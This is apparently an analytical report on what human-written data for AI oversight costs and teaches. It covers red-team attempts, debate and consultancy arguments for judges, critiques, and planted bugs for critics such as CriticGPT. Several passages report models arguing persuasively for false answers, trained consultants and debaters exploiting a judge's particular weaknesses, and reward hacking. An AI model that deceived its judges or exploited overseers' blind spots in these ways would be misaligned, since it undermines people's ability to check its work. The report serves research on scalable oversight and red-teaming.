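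The comparison is rough and probably favors the linguists, who could skip unpromising passages and whose successes had not yet been through human validation. If validators rejected a third of those successes, the linguists' total would rise to about $66. A developer could also save money on the crowdworkers by checking only questions that software marked as having fooled the model, but that software makes mistakes. Across all 100 of their questions, Romero Diaz and colleagues counted ten successes that it had wrongly marked as failures. In general, experts gain the advantage when checking is slow and needs expertise, as it does for a legal argument, but their higher wage is harder to justify when a program can check the work in seconds.

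### The price of a new kind of fault

A usable example may still teach a model little if the training set already has fifty like it. Variety matters for critics in particular, since McAleese and colleagues' critic learned to ignore types of error that were rare among its planted bugs. A developer that wants variety can extend the formula:

cost per new kind of fault = cost per usable example ÷ share of usable examples that show a new kind

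If crowdworkers' examples cost $5 each and one in a hundred shows a new kind of fault, each new kind costs $500 to find. If an expert's examples cost $50 each and one in five shows a new kind, each new kind costs $250. The share of examples that show a new kind will usually fall as the collection grows, so a price from a small trial may not hold for a large order.

Writers have good reason to reuse a trick that works, because it makes later successes quicker to produce and so lowers the cost per success, but those later successes add less to what a model can learn. Romero Diaz and colleagues, for example, noticed that the model preferred short answers, so they asked questions that needed long ones, such as the "full location" of a television show's plot. The red-teaming study's successes are similarly concentrated. All 386 came from 42 pairings of a banking task with an attacker's goal, about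 nine for each. Dividing the $20,000 by 42 gives $476 a pairing, which is only a loose guide to the price of a new kind of attack, because the same trick can work on many pairings and there can be many ways to attack a single pairing.

Repetition can also waste computing power. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that training on one long task costs $480 per run if a model attempts it 64 times, using 500,000 tokens each time at $15 per million. Reusing the task in five runs costs $2,400. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it benefits if developers buy expensive ones. A developer running its own model may also pay less than $15 per million tokens. Still, a $200 task that teaches nothing new could waste far more than its price. The computing cost is small for short texts, since 64 attempts at a 2,000-token critique would cost $1.92 at the same rate.

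## Arguments written for judges

Someone who writes arguments for a judge defends an assigned answer, sometimes a false one, using a source that the judge can't read in full. Researchers use these arguments to test whether a judge can find the correct answer with the help of better-informed people or models.

In a debate, two writers defend opposing answers, one of which is correct. In a consultancy, the judge hears a single consultant, who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories.

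### Freelance writers at $21 an hour

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing platform Upwork for *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They had 112 applicants, 24 of whom completed a paid test. For each story, the writers wrote about 14 arguments of up to 500 characters and selected short quotations as evidence. They received $18 per story, plus a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. Each argument cost about $1.79, excluding recruitment and judging.

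The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds with the story to answer each question. They did better when they also saw the writers' quotations, but adding the arguments didn't help further. Of the 91 judges the team surveyed, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, some after finding them misleading.

One possible explanation was that the two sides never answered each other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), paying Upwork writers about $20 an hour to rebut the earlier arguments. The judges, also from Upwork, were the more accurate half of a larger trial group. They answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments and 72.2% with arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bad writing probably doesn't explain the lack of improvement, since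 team members rated the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average.

### Student debaters at New York University

Michael and colleagues used the same kind of question but let the judges see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. Judges could question the debaters and continue the debate for as long as they wanted, with a small deduction from their score.

The team recruited 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student with six years' experience of Jewish legal argument. They completed 413 sessions. GPT-4 did the arguing in some of these, but all the judges were human.

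| Format | Who argued | Sessions | Judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | People | 154 | 84% |
| Debate | GPT-4 | 87 | 78% |
| Consultancy | People | 96 | 74% |
| Consultancy | GPT-4 | 76 | 80% |

Human debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for human consultancies. The team estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

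The project took nearly a year from the first trials to the final results. The paper gives no hourly rate, so the cost per debate is unknown. Each human debate needed three people, two of whom had to read a story of about 5,000 words. Reusing a story for several questions reduced the reading time per debate.

### Why skill helped in one format and hurt in the other

The human arguers were more skilled than GPT-4, and they produced both the highest accuracy and the lowest. In consultancy, the reason is simple arithmetic. If the consultant is honest half of the time,

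judges' accuracy = 50% + (honest consultants' success rate − dishonest consultants' success rate) ÷ 2

GPT-4 convinced judges 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong one, so judges were right about 80% of the time overall. With human consultants, judges were right 74% of the time. Dishonest consultants deceived them 40% of the time, which implies that honest ones convinced them about 88% of the time. People were therefore more convincing than GPT-4 on both sides, but their advantage was larger when they were lying (27 points) than when they were telling the truth (about 14 points).

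In a debate, a skilled liar faces an equally skilled opponent who has read the same story and can quote what the liar left out. The judges' mistakes fit this explanation. In 52% of the wrong verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which would happen more often with a more skilled liar. In 46% of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, a mistake that more skilled debaters would make less often. But these percentages come from only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format.

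The evidence that debate beats consultancy when people do the arguing is moderately good. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. If the two formats were equally accurate, a gap that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The result was still just significant after the team allowed for differences between judges. However, the team collected debates from February to August 2023 and added consultancy only in June, so participants had more practice at debating, which may explain some of the gap.

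There is less evidence that skill raises accuracy in debate and lowers it in consultancy. Accuracy differed by six points between the students and GPT-4 in each format, and a rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a margin of error of about 10 points for debate and 13 for consultancy. The difference in deception is better supported, because the 27-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points even if only about half of the consultancies were dishonest. GPT-4 also differed from the students in ways other than skill, because its developers had trained it to be honest and it often repeated quotations.

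### When models did the arguing

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the effect of skill more directly by varying the arguers' persuasiveness while keeping the judge the same. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write as many as 16 versions of an argument and used another model to pick the one most likely to convince a judge. An AI judge reached the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debates and 78% with consultancies, compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers.

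These results support Michael and colleagues' explanation and help explain why Parrish and colleagues found no benefit. Khan and colleagues' judges did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished debate, so the chance to ask questions probably didn't make the difference. Hiding the story from the judges is a likelier reason. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that in other experiments, debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

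Models can also write debates cheaply. Two debaters who each write 16 versions of a 150-word argument in each of three rounds produce about 19,000 tokens. At a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, the writing costs 29 cents, and having the models read the story and choose among the versions costs extra. The freelancers' two opening arguments and two rebuttals cost about $8. Human judging was still expensive. Khan and colleagues used more than 1,000 hours of paid time to collect 6,476 judgments, an average of at least nine minutes each.

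Stories give judges no reason to favour one answer in advance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead studied COVID-19, on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, to judge factual claims about it. GPT-4o made the arguments, using reference sources that it could cite.

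Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with consultancy it fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Among judges with mainstream views, final accuracy was about 15 points higher with debate than with consultancy. Among sceptics, the difference was under 5 points and not statistically significant.

GPT-4o was also good at arguing for false answers in this study. In 140 consultancies, the judge began with the right answer and GPT-4o argued against it, and in about half of these the judge ended with the wrong answer. Two years earlier, GPT-4 had deceived only 13% of Michael and colleagues' judges. The tasks are too different to measure the improvement, but developers can no longer assume that models are poor at this.

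Debate helps less reliably when the judge can see all the evidence but has difficulty understanding it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One model solved a problem, a second copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. On a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no difference for the other two. In those two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge became much less likely to check the solution after reading the critic's opinion.

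Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. If this holds more widely, a developer who wants to help a judge should pay for one good independent objection before paying for a long exchange. The experiment covered only judging, so rebuttals may still be useful for training debaters.

### Training debaters and judges on debates

The human debates from New York University later became training data. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to imitate them, along with GPT-4 debates from Khan and colleagues' study. The model then improved through self-play, arguing against a copy of itself.

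At each turn in self-play, the model wrote two alternative speeches for the same side and continued the debate from each. A judge model read the finished debates, and its average confidence in the speaker's answer became the speech's reward. Training then taught the model to prefer speech A to speech B with a probability of

σ(7 × (reward of A − reward of B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If speech A led to an average confidence of 70% and speech B to 50%, the target was σ(1.4), or about 80%. The size of the difference mattered, so a slightly better speech had less influence on the model than a much better one.

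Training debaters through self-play raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 test questions. Another researcher's 2023 attempt to train debaters had found no significant gain. After self-play, the debaters quoted nearly twice as much text from the story as before. Consultants trained the same way became more convincing without making the judge more accurate. Their success also transferred less well to a different judge, which suggests they had learned the first judge's particular weaknesses.

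An untrained GPT-4-Turbo judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained the judge, too, on human verdicts from the two earlier studies, which made it more accurate and better calibrated.

The study doesn't show how much the human-written debates helped, because the debaters learned from human and GPT-4 transcripts together. Michael and colleagues' full collection contains only 250 sessions with human arguers, while self-play produced about 15,000 pairs of speeches. The human debates may have given the model a useful start, or GPT-4's debates might have been enough without them.

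More recent projects have used arguments written by models. Kenton and colleagues found that training with debate led to less reward hacking than training in which an AI judge graded answers directly. They also describe 2025 work by Lang and colleagues that, unlike their own, trained the weaker supervising model on text from stronger debaters. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training improved accuracy on mathematics problems, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Carro and colleagues add that consistent errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that a varied panel of judges may reduce this risk.

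### Elite debaters against AI

University students may not show what the best human arguers can do. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy questions, had three weeks' notice and spent about eight paid hours on research.

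Members of the British public rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with a debater or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than an unrelated chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

The paper includes enough detail to estimate the cost of the debaters' conversations. The debaters earned £30 an hour, plus bonuses averaging £159 each and a share of £2,500 in prizes. The table's figures are based on the assumption that the hourly rate also applied to practice and to the conversations themselves.

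| Expense | Calculation | Total | Per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 56 people × 8 hours × £30 | £13,440 | £13.05 |
| Practice | 56 people × 1.5 hours × £30 | £2,520 | £2.45 |
| Conversations | 1,030 × 14 minutes at £30 an hour | £7,210 | £7.00 |
| Bonuses | 56 people × £159 | £8,904 | £8.64 |
| Prizes | £1,000 + £750 + £500 + £250 | £2,500 | £2.43 |
| Total | | £34,574 | £33.57 |

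The true cost was higher, because the estimate leaves out time spent waiting for a partner, payments to the members of the public, and the researchers' work. Preparation accounts for nearly half of the total, so if each debater had held twice as many conversations on the same questions, the cost per conversation would have fallen to about £25.

The same method gives rough figures for the other groups in the study, using 14 minutes per conversation throughout.

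| Who argued | Hourly pay | Estimated cost per conversation | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | £12 | £3 | 4.7 points |
| Crowdworkers who did best in a tournament | £24 | £16 | 7.2 points |
| Professional fundraisers | £140 | £35 | 6.9 points |
| Elite debaters | £30 | £34 | 8.3 points |

An elite debater's conversation cost about eleven times as much as an ordinary crowdworker's and had less than twice the effect. The best crowdworkers came within about a point of the debaters at half the price, £16. That price excludes the three-week tournament of 9,475 conversations used to find them. A developer that already employs many writers could identify its best arguers from their past results and avoid most of that expense.

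In a typical conversation, AI wrote about 1,800 words, which would cost less than 4 US cents at $15 per million tokens. No individual person in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average.

Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this coaching, their effect was 9.7 points, but the improvement was too small to rule out chance. The debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

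### Persuasion and truth

The AI's advantage came largely from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers limited its speed and length. Across the groups, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought an arguer had lied had almost no relation to the share of the arguer's claims that were inaccurate.

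An experiment of this kind measures how much people's views change, in whichever direction they are led. Its policy questions had no correct answers, and no opponent challenged the arguer's claims. A judge has to find the correct answer, so an argument that convinces the judge of a false one makes the judge less accurate. A developer that pays for whichever arguments win most often may therefore get longer lists of claims without getting a more accurate judge. To avoid this, the developer can use questions with known answers and compare the judge's accuracy with and without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues made that comparison and found that competent arguments were not helping.

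Persuasiveness alone is now a weak reason to hire people to argue. When the AI's messages were as short and slow as the debaters', it only tied with them, so its lead might disappear under the word limits that many debate experiments impose. But even if a model only ties with a champion debater, it is still far cheaper.

People could still supply arguments that models don't produce. Michael and colleagues warn against training only with debaters that have already learned to be honest, because these debaters might never learn to answer the strongest dishonest strategies. They suggest having people act as both debaters and judges to look for weaknesses. A specialist might also know misleading arguments that are common in their field but rare in models' writing.

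A developer could find out cheaply whether its own judge needs human-written arguments. At the freelancers' rate of $1.79 each, 200 arguments for false answers would cost about $360, and specialists' would cost more. The developer would run the judge on these and on model-written arguments for the same answers, and buy more only if the human-written arguments caused mistakes that the model-written ones did not.

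## Critiques and planted errors

People who write training data for a critic can search ordinary answers for faults or plant faults themselves. OpenAI relied on the first method for the critic it trained in 2022 and turned to the second for CriticGPT in 2024.

### Training a critic on people's comments

Saunders and colleagues used contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour, but don't report the rate. All were fluent in English, most were native speakers, and the work needed no specialist knowledge. A contractor read a short story or article, then pointed out what was wrong with a summary of one aspect of it. Each critique had to make a single, specific point, so "This answer could be better" was unacceptable.

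The training set contained 15,277 critiques of these summaries, another 19,194 from related tasks, and 41,724 judgments of whether a model's critique was helpful. Contractors spent up to about ten minutes on each summary. At a hypothetical $20 an hour, the critiques of these summaries would have cost about $51,000 if each had taken ten minutes. The true cost was probably lower, because contractors often wrote several critiques of the same summary.

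To test whether the trained critic could help people notice hidden flaws, the team asked contractors to write summaries with a serious flaw that readers would easily miss, along with a critique identifying it. Other contractors then reviewed the summaries. Those who saw up to eight critiques from the model found the intended flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked alone. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so a gap this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The contractors who planted the flaws judged 71% of the reviewers' critiques valid when written with the model's help and 73% when written without it, so the help did not noticeably lower their quality.

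Contractors still rated the critic's critiques as helpful much less often than human ones. Saunders and colleagues trained it only to imitate the contractors' critiques, and they point out that such a model is unlikely to write one that no contractor would have written. Hiring better writers should therefore raise the limit on what the critic can do, although the team did not test this.

The critiques also left out some of what the model could detect. The model was better at choosing between two summaries when it scored them directly than when it wrote critiques for people to assess. This gap did not clearly shrink in larger models.

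### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

Code takes longer to review than a summary. Programmers on the CriticGPT project spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up, and they declined only 4% of tasks, but they still missed many planted bugs. After reading the critiques, McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to people making fewer comments than the models did. They ranked gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliar code libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third.

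Planting gets around this problem because the person who plants a bug already knows where it is. The work went as follows:

1. The contractor edited code that ChatGPT had written, adding a subtle bug, and explained the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor ran the current critic on the altered code three times and checked that it missed the bug at least once.
3. The contractor compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one made from their own explanation. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it caught the planted bug, missed another serious problem, or invented one. They also gave it an overall score.
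4. OpenAI trained a reward model on the overall rankings and used it to train the critic by reinforcement learning.

More experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the work, typically 14% of a contractor's tasks. Contractors tended to rate their own explanations higher than independent raters did, though they sometimes admitted that a model's critique was better.

The test in the second step was fairly lenient, since a bug passed if the critic missed it at least once in three attempts. If the critic catches a bug with probability q on each independent attempt, the bug passes with probability 1 − q³. A bug that the critic catches half the time would pass 87.5% of the time, and one that it catches 80% of the time would pass 49% of the time. If the critic had to miss the bug on all three attempts, those figures would fall to 12.5% and 0.8%. A stricter test would select harder bugs, but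 contractors would have to discard far more of the bugs they wrote, which would raise the cost of each usable one.

OpenAI did not strictly enforce even the lenient test, but the test still made the bugs noticeably subtler and harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. The team updated the critic twice during the project, so many of the later bugs had to get past an early CriticGPT rather than ordinary ChatGPT.

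If code with planted bugs looked different from untouched code, a critic might learn to recognise the alteration instead of understanding the bug. The team tested for this by training other models to tell the two apart. Small models struggled, which suggests that the contractors left no obvious trace.

### What CriticGPT gained

Contractors compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. On ChatGPT's own bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critique to a person's 63% of the time (with a margin of error of about 5 points). On planted bugs, they preferred model-written critiques more than 80% of the time. People had an advantage on ChatGPT's own bugs because the team had taken them from cases where a rater had already noticed the problem.

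McAleese and colleagues also estimated, by extrapolating from smaller models, that an ordinary ChatGPT model would need about 30 times the pre-training compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT. Pre-training compute is the computing power used in the first and most expensive stage of training. The comparison favors CriticGPT because it had trained on this kind of bug, while the ordinary model had no special training as a critic.

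Critics trained without planted bugs did worse at finding both planted and natural bugs, which is better evidence for planting. The contractors' bugs therefore helped critics find natural bugs too, even though the two kinds differ.

Some of the benefit extended beyond code. The team ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a rater had called flawless, most of which contained no code. When the critic reported a problem, people who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters saw answers that the first rater had called flawless, but no critiques, they gave only 6% a similarly low rating. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had picked out, but picking out bad answers is itself useful. A developer might plant bugs in code, where errors are easy to define,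 and get some benefit in fields where planting errors is harder.

CriticGPT also invented problems more often than people did. When contractors edited its critiques, they deleted many comments and seldom added new ones. The edited critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's own and were about as comprehensive. Contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time, and they preferred CriticGPT's unedited critiques to unaided human ones about as often.

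### Estimating the size and cost of the dataset

McAleese and colleagues don't report the number of training examples or the contractors' pay. They do list the total and average lengths of the texts in tokens, and dividing the total by the average gives the number of texts.

| Text | Total tokens | Average tokens | Estimated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with altered code | 798,900 | 109.58 | 7,300 |
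| Contractors' critiques of altered code | 916,000 | 125.89 | 7,300 |
| Model critiques of altered code | 6.8 million | 310.36 | 21,900 |
| Questions with unaltered code | 528,000 | 92.45 | 5,700 |
| Model critiques of unaltered code | 5.2 million | 225.55 | 23,100 |

In line with the procedure, each altered program has one human critique and three model critiques, and each unaltered program has four model critiques. The dataset therefore has about 7,300 examples with human descriptions of planted bugs. These make up 56% of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the team's remark that the large majority of the training data came from planting.

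The cost is much less certain because the paper does not report how long it takes to plant a bug, test it and rate four critiques. The 50-minute median is for writing a critique from scratch. The table below shows three possibilities.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed time per example | 30 minutes | 50 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Assumed hourly cost | $30 | $60 | $110 |
| Cost per example | $15 | $50 | $165 |
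| Cost of 7,300 examples | $110,000 | $365,000 | $1.2 million |

The $30 and $110 rates are the lowest and highest company medians for software work advertised in December 2026, more than two years after the project. The $60 rate is hypothetical. The totals leave out data companies' fees, discarded bugs, second reviews, computing, and the comparisons of unaltered code. Even so, $1.2 million is very little compared with the cost of pre-training a model with 30 times GPT-4's compute.

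### What the critic inherited from its writers

Relative to ChatGPT, CriticGPT performed better on planted bugs than on natural ones, having learned to omit errors that contractors rarely planted. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a comment about a particular fault raises a critique's rating by g if the fault is real and lowers it by c if it isn't. The comment improves the expected rating only when

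p > c ÷ (g + c),

where p is the probability that the fault is real. If g is four times c, the comment is worth making when p is above 20%. Now take a suspicious-looking line of code that really is faulty 30% of the time in ChatGPT's ordinary output. If contractors seldom plant that fault, such lines might be faulty only 10% of the time in the training data. The critic would then get higher ratings by saying nothing, although its users would want the comment.

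OpenAI partly made up for the missing comments with a search at the time of use. The software forces the critic to begin a comment on some passage of the code, samples four versions, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then extends those two in the same way, for four rounds in all, which produces 28 critiques. From these it chooses the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised.

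A larger k favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also raise more false alarms. Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT on natural bugs, partly because it was more cautious and had less training. The search made it more comprehensive than ChatGPT. But the reward model had learned from the same contractors' ratings, so it might undervalue the faults they neglected.

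On the hard competition problems where critiques gave no significant help, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a passing program and a failing one, without running either. Their accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder.

The team suspects that the critic had too little computing power. ChatGPT needed many attempts to produce a correct solution to a hard problem, whereas the critic had one attempt at each program. The critic was also an early version, without the search, so a stronger one might do better. The method of planting may also contribute, because contractors can plant only the faults they understand, and usually in a few lines. A failed attempt at a hard problem may rest on a mistaken idea that affects the whole program. McAleese and colleagues did not study bugs spread over many lines.

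### Errors planted by models and programs

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models might learn to plant errors more like the ones they make naturally. Models can already plant errors in bulk. In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add 8,808 bugs to competition programs, with one request per bug.

The models that wrote these bugs worked from categories of human error. Each request listed five, such as faults in loops or conditions, which Granger and colleagues took from a survey of errors by people learning to program. They considered natural model errors more realistic but found it infeasible to collect them at scale. They checked only that each altered program was still valid code, so some of the alterations may have done no harm. SWE-smith ran tests to confirm each bug, and of those inserted directly by a model, only 56% made a test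 fail. At that rate, about 4,900 of Granger and colleagues' 8,808 bugs would work. They present the collection as a first benchmark, where ineffective bugs matter less than they would in training data.

In *CORRECT*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to make planted errors more realistic by basing them on failures that people had labelled. They used logs of several AI agents cooperating on a task, where the aim is to find the step that first caused the task to fail. They matched each successful log with the most similar labelled failure. GPT-5 then planned where a comparable mistake could occur, and a model wrote the faulty step in the style of the original log. The resulting benchmark has more than 2,000 logs.

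Four experts spent over 120 hours examining a mixture of planted and genuine errors. They judged 47% of the planted errors and 42% of the genuine ones to be genuine, so they did no better than guessing.

Planting errors can cost more or less than human labelling, depending on the token price, though Yu and colleagues describe their method as cheap. Producing the benchmark took over 3 billion tokens, or about 1.5 million per log, which would cost $22.50 per log at $15 per million tokens and $2.25 at $1.50 per million. Experts had labelled an earlier collection of almost 200 failures in a little over 30 hours, which comes to roughly $15 per failure at a hypothetical $100 an hour. Planted errors have the advantage that their location is known, whereas the experts disagreed about more than half of the earlier labels.

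A model may learn little even from an error that looks genuine to an expert. Yu and colleagues built their main detector without training it on the planted errors. They had a model condense labelled failures into short descriptions of what tends to go wrong, then showed GPT-5 the descriptions most similar to each new log. This raised the share of failures in which GPT-5 found the exact step that went wrong from 8.6% to 17.2% on one set of tests. The percentages imply about 58 tests, so GPT-5 found about five more errors. Randomly chosen descriptions raised the share to 12.1%. Fine-tuning a small model on failure logs left its score on these tests unchanged at 3.5%.

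In other tests, accuracy stopped improving after a few dozen descriptions. If that holds more widely, a developer with a strong model may get more from a small number of carefully explained human examples than from thousands of similar ones.

### When realistic errors fail to teach

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested whether training with planted errors would get models to notice and fix their own mistakes. They started with correct step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles, and used a hand-written program to insert one to four wrong steps into a fifth of the solutions. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each wrong step. Three small models learned to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

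The program imitated mistakes that the researchers had seen such models make, including errors in carrying digits. To test it, the researchers took each model's multiplication errors and ran the program 10,000 times at the same point in the solution. It reproduced at least 95% of the errors exactly.

Even so, the models learned mainly to recognise the errors the program had planted. On Sudoku, a Qwen model recognised 94% of the planted errors but only 8% of those made by a copy of the model trained on correct solutions alone. For a Gemma model on multiplication, the figures were 83% and 20%. Qwen did better on multiplication, recognising 78% of the copy's errors, but it corrected only 40%. Sometimes it flagged a mistake and then repeated it. Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third.

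Wu and colleagues blame a mismatch in context. Their program planted an error at a random step, while a model's own errors depend on the problem it is solving. The weakness that leads a model to a wrong sum may also keep it from noticing the mistake when it checks its work. A critic examining another model's work might not share that weakness, and larger models might learn more from the same data. Buyers of planted errors still risk getting a collection that has the right types of error in sensible proportions but prepares a model badly for natural ones.

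The team also tried asking language models to plant the errors, but the models often revealed the mistake by mentioning it, or made implausible mistakes. Yu and colleagues had more success with GPT-5, perhaps because they had it adapt a real failure.

### Critiques written from known solutions

When the correct answer is known, a developer can have a model explain naturally occurring errors instead of planting new ones. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saved the right and wrong solutions that a model produced while learning mathematics. A small model compared each one with the known solution, which served the same purpose as the contractor's bug description. The small model then explained step by step why the saved solution was correct or incorrect, without revealing that it had seen the answer. Each critique ended with a verdict of true or false, and the researchers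 kept only the critiques whose verdicts were right.

The researchers first trained a critic to imitate these critiques, then improved it by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers, using no human-written critiques at any stage. They had to balance right and wrong solutions, because when most were wrong, the critic learned to call every solution wrong.

In use, the critic wrote 16 critiques of each of 16 solutions to a problem. The final answer came from a weighted vote over the solutions' answers, in which a solution counted for more the more often the critic had judged it correct. The table shows the share of problems answered correctly across five mathematics tests.

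| How the answer was chosen | Solver with 1.5 billion parameters | Solver with 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 55.7% | 61.8% |
| Critic trained on 50,000 GPT-4o critiques | 55.6% | 61.7% |
| New critic after imitation only | 55.5% | 62.2% |
| New critic after reinforcement learning | 58.2% | 63.0% |

Training on imitation alone added almost nothing to a majority vote, even when the critiques came from GPT-4o, a much stronger model. Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning, although Yang and colleagues found that step difficult without some imitation first. The gain was modest for a method that required 256 critiques per problem.

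These critiques were very cheap. The team trained the larger critic on about 116,000 examples. At a hypothetical 1,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, writing them would cost $1,740, not counting rejected critiques. At $50 each, the middle estimate for CriticGPT's planted examples, 116,000 examples would cost $5.8 million.

The low price depends on a simple check that does not cover the explanation, so a critique with the right verdict but the wrong reason can still enter the training set. This does little harm if a program uses only the verdict, but a person who relies on the critique to find the fault could waste time or reject a sound step. If people will rely on the critiques in this way, a developer might pay an expert to review a sample of the explanations.

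### Where developers might still pay human critics

Developers now have little reason to pay people for ordinary critiques when a mathematics problem has a known answer or a program has good tests. They have more reason to use human critics in law, medicine and other fields without answer keys or test suites. The grading checklists that clinicians wrote for Shah and colleagues are much like critiques prepared in advance. Data companies still advertise well-paid jobs in these fields, but the adverts cover many kinds of AI training, so it's unclear from them how much critique writing developers buy.

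CriticGPT's method could work in these fields because it needs only someone who can make a realistic mistake and explain it. A doctor might change the dose in a treatment plan for a patient with kidney disease to an unsafe one, then record why it is unsafe. If each example took 50 minutes at $150 an hour, it would cost $125, and a set as large as CriticGPT's would cost about $910,000.

The developer could spend less by buying 300 such examples for $37,500 and having a model adapt them to other cases, as Yu and colleagues did with labelled failures. Nobody has shown that this would train a good medical critic, and the doctors would have to confirm that the adapted errors were still errors. The doctors could also use part of their time to collect mistakes that models had made in real treatment plans. These would take longer to find than planted errors take to write, but without them the developer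 couldn't tell whether the critic had learned to find mistakes other than the kinds the example writers tend to plant.

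## Red-team attempts written by people

Someone who plants an error in a good answer chooses the fault, but a red-team attempt succeeds only if the target model fails. The cost of a successful attempt therefore depends on the model as well as the writer. When a developer trains the model on successful attempts, new ones usually take longer to produce.

### How an attempt becomes training data

Developers collect attempts in rounds:

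1. A person writes an input and sees how the target responds. A chatbot gives a reply, while a safety classifier returns a score.
2. The writer or another worker labels the result. For a safety classifier, the label records whether the text really belongs in the forbidden category. For a reward model, it records which of two replies is worse.
3. The developer adds the labelled texts to the training set and retrains the model.
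4. People attack the retrained model, which should now resist much of what worked before.

A safety classifier improves most from training on texts it has misclassified, so the developer may pay for many attempts to get one valuable example. Some of the other attempts are still useful. If a writer submits a text as harmful and the labellers judge it harmless, it becomes an example of what to allow. Even fewer attempts are wasted when training a reward model, because it is trained on comparisons between replies, and one of two replies is usually worse whether or not the attempt succeeded.

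### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected 38,961 attempts to make its early chatbots say harmful things. The company recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 through Amazon Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for a set of five conversations and could finish at least two sets an hour, so they made $15 an hour or more. Upwork workers earned $20 an hour.

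Workers chose their own topics. At each turn, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave them two chances to catch a failure and gave Anthropic a comparison for its reward model. At the end of the conversation, they rated their own success from 0 to 4.

The crowdworkers reported success in about 35% of attempts. Anthropic spent at least $60,000 on them, or $1.54 per attempt and $4.40 per reported success. A four-turn conversation produced four comparisons, at about 39 cents each. The team estimated that engineers' time and computing raised the total cost at least tenfold.

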